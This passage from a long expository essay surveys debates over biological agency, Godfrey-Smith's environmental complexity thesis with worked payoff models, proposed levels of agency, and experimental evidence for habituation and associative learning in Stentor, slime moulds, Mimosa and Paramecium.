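Walsh joined the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek to make the empirical case in *Bridging the Explanatory Gaps* (2022). They define biological agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to what it encounters, and say the term implies neither consciousness nor intention. They argue that gene-centred biology leaves gaps in explaining how organisms develop their traits, how they inherit them, and how complex new traits arise.

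One of their examples is an experiment on inheritance in a common herb, *Polygonum*. Experimenters took parent plants from a single genetic line, kept some short of water and gave others plenty, then grew the offspring of both groups in identical dry conditions. The offspring of the drought-stressed parents grew significantly larger root systems, and their roots extended faster. Since the two groups of offspring had the same genes and growing conditions, the difference came from how much water their parents had received.

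An older experiment fits the idea of agency better. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Polygonum persicaria. III. The Evolution of Ecological Breadth* (Sultan and Bazzaz, 1993) reports on 15 genotypes from two natural populations, one from a site much richer in nutrients than the other. When nutrients were very scarce, all the genotypes put a larger share of their growth into roots, yet their leaf area relative to plant size and the nitrogen in their leaves and seeds stayed surprisingly constant. Different genotypes could reach similar results through different combinations of fixed and flexible traits. Reaching the same end by different means is a usual mark of goal-directedness.

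Sultan, Moczek and Walsh support their claim about evolution with examples from animals. *Polypterus* is a fish with lungs. When it is raised on land and has to walk on its fins, its gait, posture and skeleton change within its lifetime in ways that parallel the fossils of the first vertebrates to come ashore. Tadpoles that normally eat detritus remodel their guts when they have to eat meat, in some of the same ways that specialised meat-eating lineages have. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh suggest that such adjustments may steer new variation towards forms that work.

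### What agency adds to the example

In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject both the evolutionary claim and the claim that organisms in general are agents. They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but regard this capacity as something for biologists to explain. They think natural selection explains it, except in human beings, who can set themselves arbitrary new goals.

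Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist who agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne, quotes their main arguments in *A new paper attacking the idea of “purpose, agency, and goals”* (2025), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. One is that experimenters studying a healing wound can block a signalling molecule and see whether the wound still closes, but they cannot remove the body's agency and see what changes. They can only infer the goal of healing from what the body does, so the goal does not help them predict when healing will fail, for example when a tumour forms. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that if outcomes are our only evidence of goals, we could just as well say that a stem cell that dies without specialising had the goal of dying.

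They also find the idea of self-determination obscure. Development is the organism going through the stages of its life, so it is hard to see how an organism could fail to take part in it.

These objections are strong in the *Polygonum* example. A physiologist will ask what a drought-stressed parent passes to its seeds. Jacob Herman and Sultan have since found that part of the answer is methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, and that genetic lines differ in how they respond to parental drought. An evolutionary biologist will ask whether dry years tend to follow dry years where the plants live. If they do, selection would favour parents that prepare their seeds for drought. Once we have both answers, it adds little to say that the plant regulates its growth in order to persist.

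The experiment is good evidence that plants inherit more than a DNA sequence. But neither designing it nor drawing that conclusion required the concept of biological agency. The finding that best fits Walsh's view, the constancy of the leaves, is almost three decades older than the 2022 paper. This supports DiFrisco and Gawne's charge that the agency perspective has not yet led to new experimental research.

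However, the wound-healing argument proves less than it seems to. Botanists find it worth comparing the drought tolerance of different species, even though nobody can remove a plant's drought tolerance and leave everything else about it unchanged. They can make these comparisons because they can measure drought tolerance without relying on how one plant happened to fare. The measures of goal-directedness that biologists have tried so far are at best a start toward measuring agency in the same way.

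Coyne makes a simpler objection in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024). He argues that what Sultan, Moczek and Walsh call agency is an evolved norm of reaction, the range of forms that a single genotype produces in different environments. For example, cats grow thicker fur in winter because selection favoured genes that respond to cold. Coyne concedes that the drought effect may be adaptive, but calls it an exception and says that such environmentally caused changes rarely last more than two or three generations. Okasha similarly told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that "agency" is often only a fancy synonym for plasticity.

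Coyne also disputes the explanatory gaps that agency is supposed to fill. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh point out that 115 sites in the human genome together account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in adults' body mass index, and that a study of some 700,000 people raised the figure only to 6 per cent. Comparisons between relatives suggest that genes account for 40 to 70 per cent. Coyne replies that genome surveys miss rare variants and those with very small effects, and that much larger samples have almost closed a similar gap for height. If he is right, most of the gap is due to insufficient data.

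On the origin of complex traits, Coyne cites a model by Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger in which a light-sensitive patch evolved into a camera-like eye in about 400,000 generations, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. This result is enough to rebut the objection that selection had too little time. But the model assumes a steady supply of small, heritable variations, and Sultan, Moczek and Walsh are asking where useful variation comes from.

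### Ball's reply

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, argues that DiFrisco and Gawne attack claims that many proponents do not make. Ball thinks agency is a real property that mechanisms produce and evolution gave to organisms, whereas some other proponents have said that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. Melting is likewise real even though it consists of molecules breaking free of one another, and biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" even though it is a series of molecular events. In a 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation, Ball also wrote that describing agency as real need not threaten standard evolutionary theory.

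Ball also argues that natural selection explains less about behaviour than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether this fox will chase this hare, which depends on how hungry it is, how risky the chase looks and whether it has cubs to tend. Whatever the fox does, we can find an adaptive reason for it afterwards, so DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint about goals applies equally to explaining behaviour by adaptation alone. But they do not rely on adaptation alone, and a neuroscientist who studies how the fox weighs hunger against danger is studying a mechanism, whether or not anyone calls the result agency.

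Another of Ball's examples is mistaken. DiFrisco and Gawne use a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to show how readily people see intentions where there are none. Ball answers that the phage's pursuit has a goal just as a fox's does. But a phage cannot propel itself and generally reaches bacteria by drifting into them, so the sceptics are right about this case. A white blood cell would have been a better example for Ball, because it steers towards bacteria.

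Ball is right that proponents differ. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that biological agency is the physical outcome of natural processes and isn't mysterious. But Rosslenbroich and colleagues explicitly separate agency from causal explanation, and DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism applies well to them. Ball's own position is easier to defend because it drops the strongest claim, that agency explains what selection cannot.

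Organisms still have a more modest role in evolution, because what they do can influence its course. Animals that take to a new food or move to a new habitat change the selection pressures on their descendants. Biologists call this behavioural drive, and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described something like it in the nineteenth century. *Is Life Just Different* concludes that it is too late to keep agency out of evolutionary theory. But behavioural drive is equally compatible with DiFrisco and Gawne's view, because selection can also explain why animals explore.

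### Fulda's two strategies

Fulda sets two requirements for agency to be a legitimate scientific concept. An account of agency must show how it fits among physical causes and that some explanations would be lost without it. Fulda thinks each leading strategy meets only one requirement.

The constitutive strategy, which Barandiaran and colleagues share with Moreno and Mossio, defines agency by the self-maintaining organisation inside the organism. This gives agency a place among physical causes, but Fulda thinks it turns explanation by goals into ordinary causal explanation.

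Walsh's dynamical strategy defines agency by the pattern of an organism's behaviour. This preserves explanation by goals but leaves out the internal processes that produce the behaviour. The strategy also defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, so it gives no precise test for what counts as an agent.

Fulda proposes to combine them, using viscosity as a model. Honey, water and milk differ greatly in molecular make-up, but all resist flow to some degree. Physicists can describe this resistance without mentioning molecules, and then look for its molecular causes. Biologists could likewise identify agents by their behaviour, and then look for the self-maintaining organisation that produces it. With *Polygonum*, they would first establish that the plants keep their leaves supplied in many conditions and by various means, and then work out the physiology.

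This is a sensible order of work, but nobody can yet use agency the way engineers use viscosity. An engineer can measure a fluid's viscosity and use the figure to predict how the fluid will flow through a new pipe.

Bourrat and Barron also doubt Walsh has shown that explanations by goals cannot be reduced to mechanical ones. They think Walsh shows only that the two are compatible. They accept a weak teleology, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a goal-directed system does, and reject a strong teleology, in which only goals could explain some of it. The weak version seems easier to defend as a claim that organisms really have goals, but it leaves open how much biologists gain by making that claim.

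### Findings that would favour each side

In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues look for experiments that could separate agency from evolved, stereotyped behaviour. They associate agency with, among other things, the ability to respond to the same situation in more than one way and to do idiosyncratic things that have no established connection with survival and may even harm it. They suggest studying social bacteria and amoebae, which live as single cells and then gather into groups, and cancer cells as they join and leave clusters. They ask whether agency can change while a cell's genes and biochemistry stay the same, and whether any behaviour remains unexplained after researchers have considered every apparently relevant cause.

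Unexplained behaviour would be weak evidence of agency, because it may be due to chance or to a cause that nobody has measured. For example, *E. coli* tumbles at random, so two identical cells in the same gradient will take different paths, and we do not need to suppose that either made a decision.

Coyne suggests a better test in passing, saying that if organisms had a developmental system that adapted them to changes that could not have occurred in the past, "then we'd have something to talk about". *Polygonum* would be a good plant for this test. Researchers could expose many genetic lines to drought, which their ancestors often faced, and to a newly invented pollutant. They could also compare populations from places where dry years tend to follow one another with populations from places where they do not.

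DiFrisco and Gawne's view would gain support if the plants adjusted usefully only to familiar stresses, and if parental drought helped the offspring only where it reliably predicted more drought. Selection for particular responses would then be enough to explain the results. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh's view would gain support if the plants also adjusted usefully to the pollutant more often than expected by chance. The sceptics could still reply that selection had favoured a general ability to adjust, and Ball would agree.

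To support the claim that agency explains evolutionary change, the researchers would have to keep populations under the new stress for many generations. The populations would need to evolve in the direction in which individual plants first adjusted, and do so more reliably than we would expect from their initial genetic variation. Even this result might show only that plasticity can guide evolution, which many biologists who have no use for the word "agency" already believe.

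The word "agency" would be useful if biologists could measure a plant's agency in some conditions and use the result to predict how well it would cope in others, more accurately than they could from its known responses and evolutionary history. Henry Potter, who works on theories of agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta that the main way to make agency a scientific concept is to develop indicators for its different dimensions. DiFrisco told the magazine that we cannot test whether organisms set their own goals unless they can report their mental states. An indicator that made successful predictions about plants would not show that they choose their goals, but it would answer the complaint that agency explains nothing.

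## Environmental complexity and the evolution of flexible behaviour

A *Polygonum* plant that prepares its seeds for drought relies on a cue that may be wrong. Any organism in changeable conditions faces the same problem, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made it central to an account of what minds are for.

### Variety that matters to the organism

In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposes that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He uses "function" in roughly Millikan's sense, meaning the effect that natural selection favoured a thing for. Complexity means variety, so an environment that is always the same is simple. Cognition is a basic set of capacities for perceiving, remembering, representing the world and making decisions.

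In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that Godfrey-Smith's last definition blurs the difference between behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach shows why this matters. The ant turns right when there is a clump of sand on its left, and left when there is one on its right, so its path looks complicated only because the beach is. The environmental complexity thesis is therefore safer as an explanation of why behaviour is flexible than as a guide to how complicated an animal's brain must be.

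According to the thesis, complexity is necessary but not sufficient for cognition to evolve. *Dewey's version* (1996), another chapter of the book, credits the American philosopher John Dewey with seeing that cognition also requires a balance between the stable and the unstable. Thinking would be unnecessary in a world that never changed and ineffective in one without regularities. For Godfrey-Smith, this means that things affecting the organism's well-being must vary and must be reliably connected to something it can detect. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give the example of a jellyfish that hunts plankton by swimming towards their glow. The plankton move about, and the glow shows where they are.

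### When flexibility pays

*Adaptive plasticity* (1996), a later chapter, covers when an organism should respond to an imperfect cue and when it should always do the same thing. The next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), adds a penalty for having the machinery that makes flexibility possible.

Suppose the environment has two states, and a different response suits each. Choosing the right response pays 10 and choosing the wrong one pays 0. The cue is right 80 per cent of the time in either state, and the machinery for using it costs 1. If p is the proportion of the time that the commoner state occurs, r the reliability of the cue and c the cost, the average payoffs are:

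Fixed behaviour: 10p

Flexible behaviour: 10r − c = 8 − 1 = 7

| How often the commoner state occurs | Fixed behaviour earns | Flexible behaviour earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 60% | 6 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |

The cue still carries information in the last row, but it is not worth following. Out of 100 occasions, the more common state occurs on 90, and the cue wrongly indicates the rare state on 18 of them. The rare state occurs on the other 10, and the cue correctly indicates it on 8. So the cue is wrong 18 of the 26 times it indicates the rare state. When the more common state occurs on only 60 occasions out of 100, the cue is right 32 of the 44 times it indicates the rarer one.

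Variety alone does not make flexible behaviour better than fixed behaviour. The first row has as much variety as two states allow, but if the cue were no better than chance, flexible behaviour would yield 4 and fixed behaviour 5.

The best strategy depends on how much each state matters as well as how often it occurs. Suppose the rare state still occurs 10 per cent of the time, but the right response to it now yields 90. Always preparing for the common state yields 9 on average, as does always preparing for the rare one, while flexible behaviour yields 13.4. If the right response to the rare state yielded 900, always preparing for it would yield 90 on average and flexible behaviour only 78.2. An organism in that position does best with a permanent defence, such as being poisonous.

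Turner and colleagues include both frequency and importance in their measure of complexity. They multiply the loss from each kind of error by how often the organism could make it, then divide the smaller result by the larger. The measure is 1 when both errors matter equally and close to 0 when one matters far more than the other. In the three cases with a rare state, it is 0.11, 1 and 0.1, and flexibility is advantageous only in the second.

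Their model also lets the sense organs and the decision rule evolve together. They apply it to a jellyfish, *Aglantha digitale*, that swims away fast when something touches it. With a lower threshold for fleeing, the jellyfish misses fewer predators but flees more often for nothing. Better sensors make both errors less common but use energy, and a blowfly's retina alone uses 8 per cent of the fly's energy. Turner and colleagues found that a mutant with poor sensors can still spread through a population if its threshold suits the danger, so flexible behaviour can begin to evolve before good sense organs exist.

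They also found that the same change in the environment can have opposite effects. In one example, predators become deadlier but no more common, which reduces the measure of complexity from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations whose sensors are already good evolve better ones, because mistakes now do more harm. In populations with poor sensors, individuals that are always on guard replace those that respond to what they sense. An animal's present surroundings are therefore a poor guide to how flexible it will be unless we also know its history.

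Organisms that have more offspring on average can still grow more slowly in number over time if a whole generation makes the same mistake. Suppose payoffs are numbers of offspring, the wrong response yields 2, and the weather makes the cue misleading everywhere in one generation out of five. Flexible organisms have 9 offspring each in four generations and 1 in the fifth, an average of 7.4. Fixed organisms live in scattered places, 60 per cent of which suit them, and average 6.8 offspring in every generation. Because growth multiplies across generations, after five generations the flexible line has grown about 6,600-fold and the fixed line about 14,500-fold. The biologist Jeremy Draghi modelled this obstacle and found that flexibility can still evolve if organisms move between separate populations.

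### Testing the prediction

In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens (2006) let captive blue jays choose between two stimuli, only one of which led to food, while a third indicated which was correct. They varied how reliable the signal was and how often each option was correct. Leaving out the resources the machinery uses, the model predicts that a jay should follow the signal when r is greater than p. The jays roughly did so, but sometimes ignored the signal when it would have helped, and ignored it when both strategies worked equally well.

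In a second experiment, jays could choose whether to see the signal, but seeing it carried a penalty. McLinn and Stephens (2010, *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*) found that making the signal less reliable, increasing the penalty or making the environment more predictable could each be enough to stop the jays using the signal. The jays again showed a bias against signals. Attending to a signal may carry a further penalty that the model omits, which would make ignoring it sensible more often.

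Both experiments tested what individual birds do, whereas the thesis is about what evolves. Fruit flies breed fast enough to test that directly. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, kept flies for 30 generations in conditions that differed in how reliably experience guided action (r in the model) and how constant the best action was (p). Together, these determined whether the flies evolved to learn or to rely on unlearned preferences. In another experiment, the reliability of smells and colours varied separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever of the two had been reliable in their environment.

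The fly experiments are the best evidence for the prediction, because the experimenters controlled the environment and could watch the flies evolve. But the flies could already learn, so the results concern how flexibility is tuned, not how it originated. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) describe the literature that tests the idea directly as still small, and criticise models for using "change" to mean quite different things.

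Comparisons between species cover more of life but are harder to interpret. Microbiologists accept that bacteria with more signalling proteins tend to live in more complex conditions, and Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* presents this as support for the thesis. It also warns that the number of proteins is not always a good guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. The argument becomes circular if researchers estimate a habitat's complexity by counting its inhabitants' signalling proteins, then use the same count to show that complex habitats produce more of them.

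The human lineage fits the thesis, but it is a single case. Human brains tripled in size, and *Environmental complexity, life history, and encephalisation in human evolution* (Grove, 2017) reports that environments became substantially more varied during the same period. Many other things also changed then, including body size and the pace of reproduction.

### Environments that mislead

In the simple model, no other organism gains when the cue is wrong. Kim Sterelny, who extends Godfrey-Smith's thesis, points out that many animals live among others that gain from misleading them. Prey hide, predators disguise themselves and rivals bluff. Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which have to tell the cuckoo's egg from their own by its colouring. The more the warblers rely on colouring, the more a cuckoo gains from laying eggs that match theirs.

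Sterelny argues that such informationally hostile environments favour animals that track important things by several cues. To see why in the model, suppose the two states are equally common, so that fixed behaviour earns 5. An animal that uses one cue, right 80 per cent of the time, still earns 7. An animal that follows the majority of three such cues, whose errors are independent, is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If its more complex machinery reduces its payoff by 2, it earns 6.96, slightly less than the simpler animal. Now suppose a mimic makes one cue no better than a coin toss. An animal that relies on that cue alone earns 4 and would do better to ignore it. The animal with three cues is still right 80 per cent of the time and earns 6.

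Real animals combine cues in this way. Turner and colleagues mention that chickens spend longer investigating an edible caterpillar if several cues suggest it might be a snake. Sterelny holds that hostile environments can also favour internal states that track how things are without being tied to one response. A warning that triggers only flight is of little use to an animal that may need to hide, fight or wait.

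The environmental complexity thesis also covers social life, because companions and rivals are a variable part of an animal's environment. Unlike weather cues, social cues have a reliability that depends on what other animals gain from them. Those animals do not always gain by deceiving; some paper wasps, for example, have distinctive faces that make it easier for nestmates to recognise them.

### Shaping the environment, and coordinating the body

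The thesis explains an organism's internal features by its surroundings, but organisms partly make their own surroundings. An animal that digs a burrow may raise the share of time it spends in one state from 60 to 90 per cent. In the model, fixed behaviour then earns 9 instead of 6, and the animal no longer needs to be flexible. Even an organism that doesn't alter its surroundings affects which variations in them matter. A mammal keeps its body temperature steady, so a cold night affects it less than it affects a lizard.

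Dewey's version of the thesis allows for this, because he thought that organisms solve problems by changing the conditions that caused them. The payoff model also works regardless of what produced the frequencies and payoffs. But the explanation no longer runs only from environment to organism, because a lineage's earlier behaviour may have produced some of the complexity it now faces.

Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, think the thesis may be less suited to explaining how the animal body first came to be organised. A multicellular body has to contract in a coordinated way before it can swim towards or away from anything. Early nervous systems may have served mainly to coordinate muscles, and only later to track the outside world.

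The jellyfish example is compatible with this order. In Turner and colleagues' account, jellyfish ancestors already swam aimlessly, and the escape response evolved when new touch receptors became linked to propulsion. Some jellyfish still cannot detect predators. Godfrey-Smith could answer that the thesis concerns why animals respond flexibly to their surroundings, whatever nervous systems first did. One could also treat the body's own parts as an environment, but then nearly any biological process would count as coping with environmental complexity. The first reply seems better, although the thesis would then not explain the origin of nervous systems.

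### Stages and levels of agency

If new kinds of uncertainty have repeatedly favoured new kinds of flexibility, it is tempting to arrange the results as a series of steps. The psychologist Michael Tomasello does this in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), which describes four kinds of agent and the uncertainty that may have favoured each:

| Kind of agent | Example | What is new | Source of uncertainty |
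|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizard | Pursues a goal flexibly and can hold back an action | Prey that move unpredictably |
| Intentional | Squirrel | Imagines possible actions and chooses between them | Rivals in its social group |
| Rational | Great ape | Understands causes and reflects on its own decisions | Fiercer competition for scattered food |
| Socially normative | Human being | Shares goals with others and follows shared standards | Dependence on partners who may let it down |

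"Normative" here refers to social standards, not to the biological norms that Barandiaran and colleagues attribute to a cell. Tomasello is interested in psychological agency, meaning the individual's flexible control of its own behaviour, and does not apply the scheme to organisms in general.

Rosslenbroich and colleagues start much earlier, because they regard being alive as already a form of agency. They propose five levels:

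| Level | What the organism does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organismic | Keeps itself going, without any external goal | A cell renewing its membrane |
| 2. Ontogenetic | Grows and matures | A plant producing leaves, then flowers, then fruit |
| 3. Directed | Acts on its surroundings, often in response to a stimulus | A bacterium following a gradient |
| 4. Directed, with extended flexibility | Chooses between routes to a goal, and can change or abandon it | A lion hunting |
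| 5. With a preconceived goal | Plans for a future unconnected with its present situation | A person arranging next week's meals |

Rosslenbroich and colleagues place Tomasello's goal-directed and intentional agents at level 4 of their own scheme, and his rational and normative agents across levels 4 and 5. They see no reason for a classification to start with reptiles, since many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. They also say that levels 3 to 5 merge into one another and that other classifications are possible.

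Even the five levels do not appear in the same order in all organisms. Single-celled organisms mainly show levels 1 and 3, whereas plants have an elaborate form of level 2 and much less of level 3. Cells in an animal's tissue lose most of the independent behaviour of level 3, although Rosslenbroich and colleagues cite experiments in which cells taken out of normal tissue found their way through mazes.

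The payoff model gives a further reason to doubt that there is a ladder. Flexibility evolves where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and can disappear where they do not, as sight has in many cave-dwelling animals. It can also be narrow. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* notes that rats readily learn to connect an illness with a taste, but not with a light or sound. Like the flies bred with reliable smells, they are good at learning one sort of thing, which does not obviously rank them above or below an animal that is good at learning another.

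Tomasello's stages form a line partly because they follow the ancestors of one species. Tracing the ancestors of honeybees or octopuses would also produce a line, but with different steps. A defender can argue that the order also reflects how later abilities depend on earlier ones. For example, an animal cannot choose between imagined actions unless it can stop itself from taking the first one that comes to mind. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by looking for animals that have the later ability without the earlier one.

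Such a test would have to compare particular abilities rather than whole species. Tomasello uses squirrels as an example of agents that imagine what they might do. Rosslenbroich and colleagues describe squirrels burying nuts for the winter by a fixed pattern of action, without planning for it. Both could be right, because a squirrel may bury nuts this way and still work out how to cross a gap between branches.

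## Learning and decision-making in single cells, slime moulds and plants

The selection experiments with flies do not show how learning began. Biologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether it requires a nervous system. The answer affects how widespread flexible control is among living things. Kagan and colleagues, for example, count a system as an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it responds, and learning is the most familiar way this happens.

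### Kinds of learning and what else could explain them

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, define learning broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that depends on experience. They note that this definition includes changes most people would not call learning, such as growing up. Psychologists therefore look for narrower patterns, each of which needs its own controls.

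In habituation, an organism responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. The decline counts as learning only if it isn't caused by tiredness or by the senses becoming less sensitive, as eyes do in bright light. To check for tiredness, experimenters switch to a different stimulus that normally produces the same response. If someone no longer jumps when a door slams but still jumps when a dog barks, tired muscles aren't the cause. Researchers call this selective decline stimulus specificity.

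Sensitisation is the opposite of habituation: after a strong or harmful stimulus, an organism responds more strongly, often to many different stimuli. To show it, experimenters need a comparison group that never received the strong stimulus, because responses might have been rising anyway.

In associative learning, an organism learns that two events go together. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food and came to salivate at the signal alone. In the other main form of associative learning, an organism learns what follows from its own action, as when a rat learns to press a lever. Sensitisation can look like Pavlov's kind of learning, because an animal that has had several shocks may jump at any sound, including the one that came before each shock. Experimenters therefore give a second group the same sounds and shocks at unrelated times. Only a difference between the groups is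 evidence that the animals linked the events.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have described a much richer capacity called unlimited associative learning. An organism with this capacity can learn about new combinations of stimuli or actions, and can build on what it has learned to learn something else. To test for it, experimenters must show that the parts of a combination do not produce the response on their own, and that the organism can learn to respond to a signal that has never itself been paired with food or harm. Nobody has shown this in an organism without neurons.

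All these experiments also need blind scoring, in which the person counting responses does not know which organisms were trained. Deciding whether a cell is clinging to a wire or a seedling has turned left is often a matter of judgement, and people tend to see what they expect.

### Habituation in a pond cell

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in a pond and filters food from the water. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball and cannot feed until it stretches out again. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes the jolt as an ambiguous signal, because a predator or harmless turbulence may have caused it. This is another case of an imperfect cue, but the cell can use a series of jolts to judge what caused them.

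In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a team at Harvard tapped dishes of cells from below. Each cell received 60 taps, rested for between one and five hours, and then received 60 more. The team tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of tapping rate and rest, and recorded 144,000 responses. When taps came a minute apart, a typical cell took about 11 taps to become half as likely to contract as it had been at first. After an hour's rest, cells reached that point in 36 per cent fewer taps. Individual cells changed quite abruptly, but at different times, so the average likelihood of contracting fell smoothly.

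Incomplete recovery alone does not explain the faster relearning. After the hour's rest, the cells were about 70 per cent as likely to contract at the first tap as they had been originally, and one of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that this explained the effect. The team tested this by comparing how fast the response was falling in each series when the cells were equally likely to contract. If the second series had merely started partway down the same curve, the rates would have matched. They differed in all 12 conditions, so the cells must have kept some trace of the first series that did not show in their current responsiveness.

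Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation. In the 1960s David Wood found that the degree of habituation depended on how many taps a cell received, not on how many times it contracted. Likewise, in the Harvard data, cells that contracted more readily at the start did not habituate sooner.

A loss of sensitivity is harder to rule out, because Wood later traced habituation in *Stentor* to the membrane channels that detect touch. In an animal, we can distinguish a change in the sense organ from a change further along the nervous system, but a single cell has no such clear division. The better argument for calling this learning is that the trace left by earlier stimulation outlasts the drop in responsiveness and affects how the cell responds hours later.

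Fairly simple chemistry could leave such a trace, but a single store of an inhibiting substance cannot explain why cells recover faster after more frequent taps. After an hour's rest, cells that had received taps one, two and three minutes apart were 70, 47 and 33 per cent as likely to contract as at the start. A single store would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each tap adds one unit of the substance, and a tenth of what is there breaks down every minute. The amount would level off at 10 units with taps a minute apart and at 3.7 with taps three minutes apart. After the last tap, it would take about 22 minutes to fall to one unit from 10, but only 12 minutes from 3.7, so cells should recover more slowly after frequent taps. A chain of stores that drain at different speeds can explain the faster recovery.

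Other models lead to a similar conclusion. Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes simulated molecular networks that habituate because some of their reactions are much faster than others. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits that would let a cell habituate and sensitise, and would make it sensitive to the spacing of training sessions.

It is less clear how closely the chemistry in *Stentor* resembles that of a brain. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes molecular machinery like that of neurons. But the paper behind that account, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that two drugs that block protein synthesis made the cells habituate faster, whereas such drugs have the opposite effect in animals. The cell may use some of the same molecules as a neuron but seems to use them differently.

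### Slime moulds on a bitter bridge, and a plant that folds its leaves

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with thousands of nuclei, and it can spread into a yellow mass that covers a dish. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour placed slime moulds at one end of a bridge of jelly with food at the other end. Some bridges contained quinine, a bitter substance that repels slime moulds. Each slime mould crossed one bridge a day, according to *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. Those on the quinine bridges were reluctant to cross at first, but became much less hesitant over five days.

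Slime moulds also habituated to caffeine. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, reports that those habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. According to the review, this rules out fatigue and a general dulling of the senses as explanations. The review also describes a follow-up study in which habituation persisted after a trained slime mould fused with another from the same clone.

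A narrower explanation remains possible. The slime mould may absorb quinine as it crosses, so that the quinine in the next bridge makes less difference to it. This effect would be as specific as learning, because absorbed quinine would not stop the slime mould from detecting caffeine. But it would not be enough to show learning, even if we called the absorbed quinine a memory. A sponge full of red dye also changes little when more dye is added, and we don't count that as learning.

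*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) tested whether absorption of the chemical fully explains habituation in slime moulds. After four days of training, the slime mould had habituated, and the tubes that carry its contents had changed from a branching pattern to a mesh. Disrupting this network after training changed the slime mould's behaviour, which should not have happened if only the stored chemical mattered. However, cutting up a slime mould may also change how it moves for reasons unrelated to memory.

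Slime moulds can also keep track of time to some extent. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a 2008 experiment in which they learned to anticipate regular puffs of cold, dry air. They slowed down at each puff, and after the puffs stopped, they slowed down again when the next one was due. The simplest explanation is that the puffs synchronise chemical rhythms the slime mould already has, and that these rhythms continue for a while after the puffs stop. This would probably count as a kind of memory, but it would not show that the slime mould had linked two events.

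*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when touched or shaken. Folded leaves catch less light, so the plant benefits from ignoring harmless disturbances such as rain. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted plants a short distance onto a soft surface. The plants soon stopped folding their leaves, but folded them again when shaken. This habituation could last a month, and it was stronger and longer-lasting in plants grown in dim light, where losing light matters more.

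The plants' weakened response lasted a month, far too long for ordinary fatigue. But shaking may be a stronger stimulus than a short fall, so a plant with weakened responses could still react to it. The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the evidence was not enough to establish habituation, and Gagliano and colleagues disputed this. A convincing test would use two stimuli that untrained plants respond to equally and train some plants on each, as Boisseau and colleagues did with slime moulds, using quinine and caffeine.

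### Association in *Paramecium*, amoebae and *Stentor*

In 1940, French put individual cells of *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, in a narrow tube and found that they became faster at escaping by swimming downwards. They looked as though they had learned the way out. But when Hinkle and Wood ran a similar test on *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam downwards more and more often even when the exit was at the top.

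The psychologist Beatrice Gelber ran a more systematic programme in the 1950s, which Gershman and colleagues reconstruct. Gelber dipped a wire into a drop of fluid containing *Paramecium* for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third dip. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such increase. The effect disappeared in the dark, which suggests that the cells were responding to light reflected or blocked by the wire. The effect lasted for three hours when the training sessions were spread out, but not when they were close together. Gelber later found that it could last up to 12 hours.

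In the original experiments, neither comparison group received bacteria without the wire. Donald Jensen objected that the wire had left bacteria behind, and that the cells were gathering at the food. Gelber replied that the fluid was routinely stirred between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than were used in the original experiments. Jensen answered that the stirring was too gentle. Katz and Deterline then repeated the training, stirred the fluid vigorously before a final test, and found no effect of the training.

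*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* presents this as support for Jensen. Gershman and colleagues disagree, because stirring spreads the bacteria away from the wire, and animals stop responding to a signal if food turns up just as often without it. They conclude that Gelber's experiments convincingly demonstrated conditioning.

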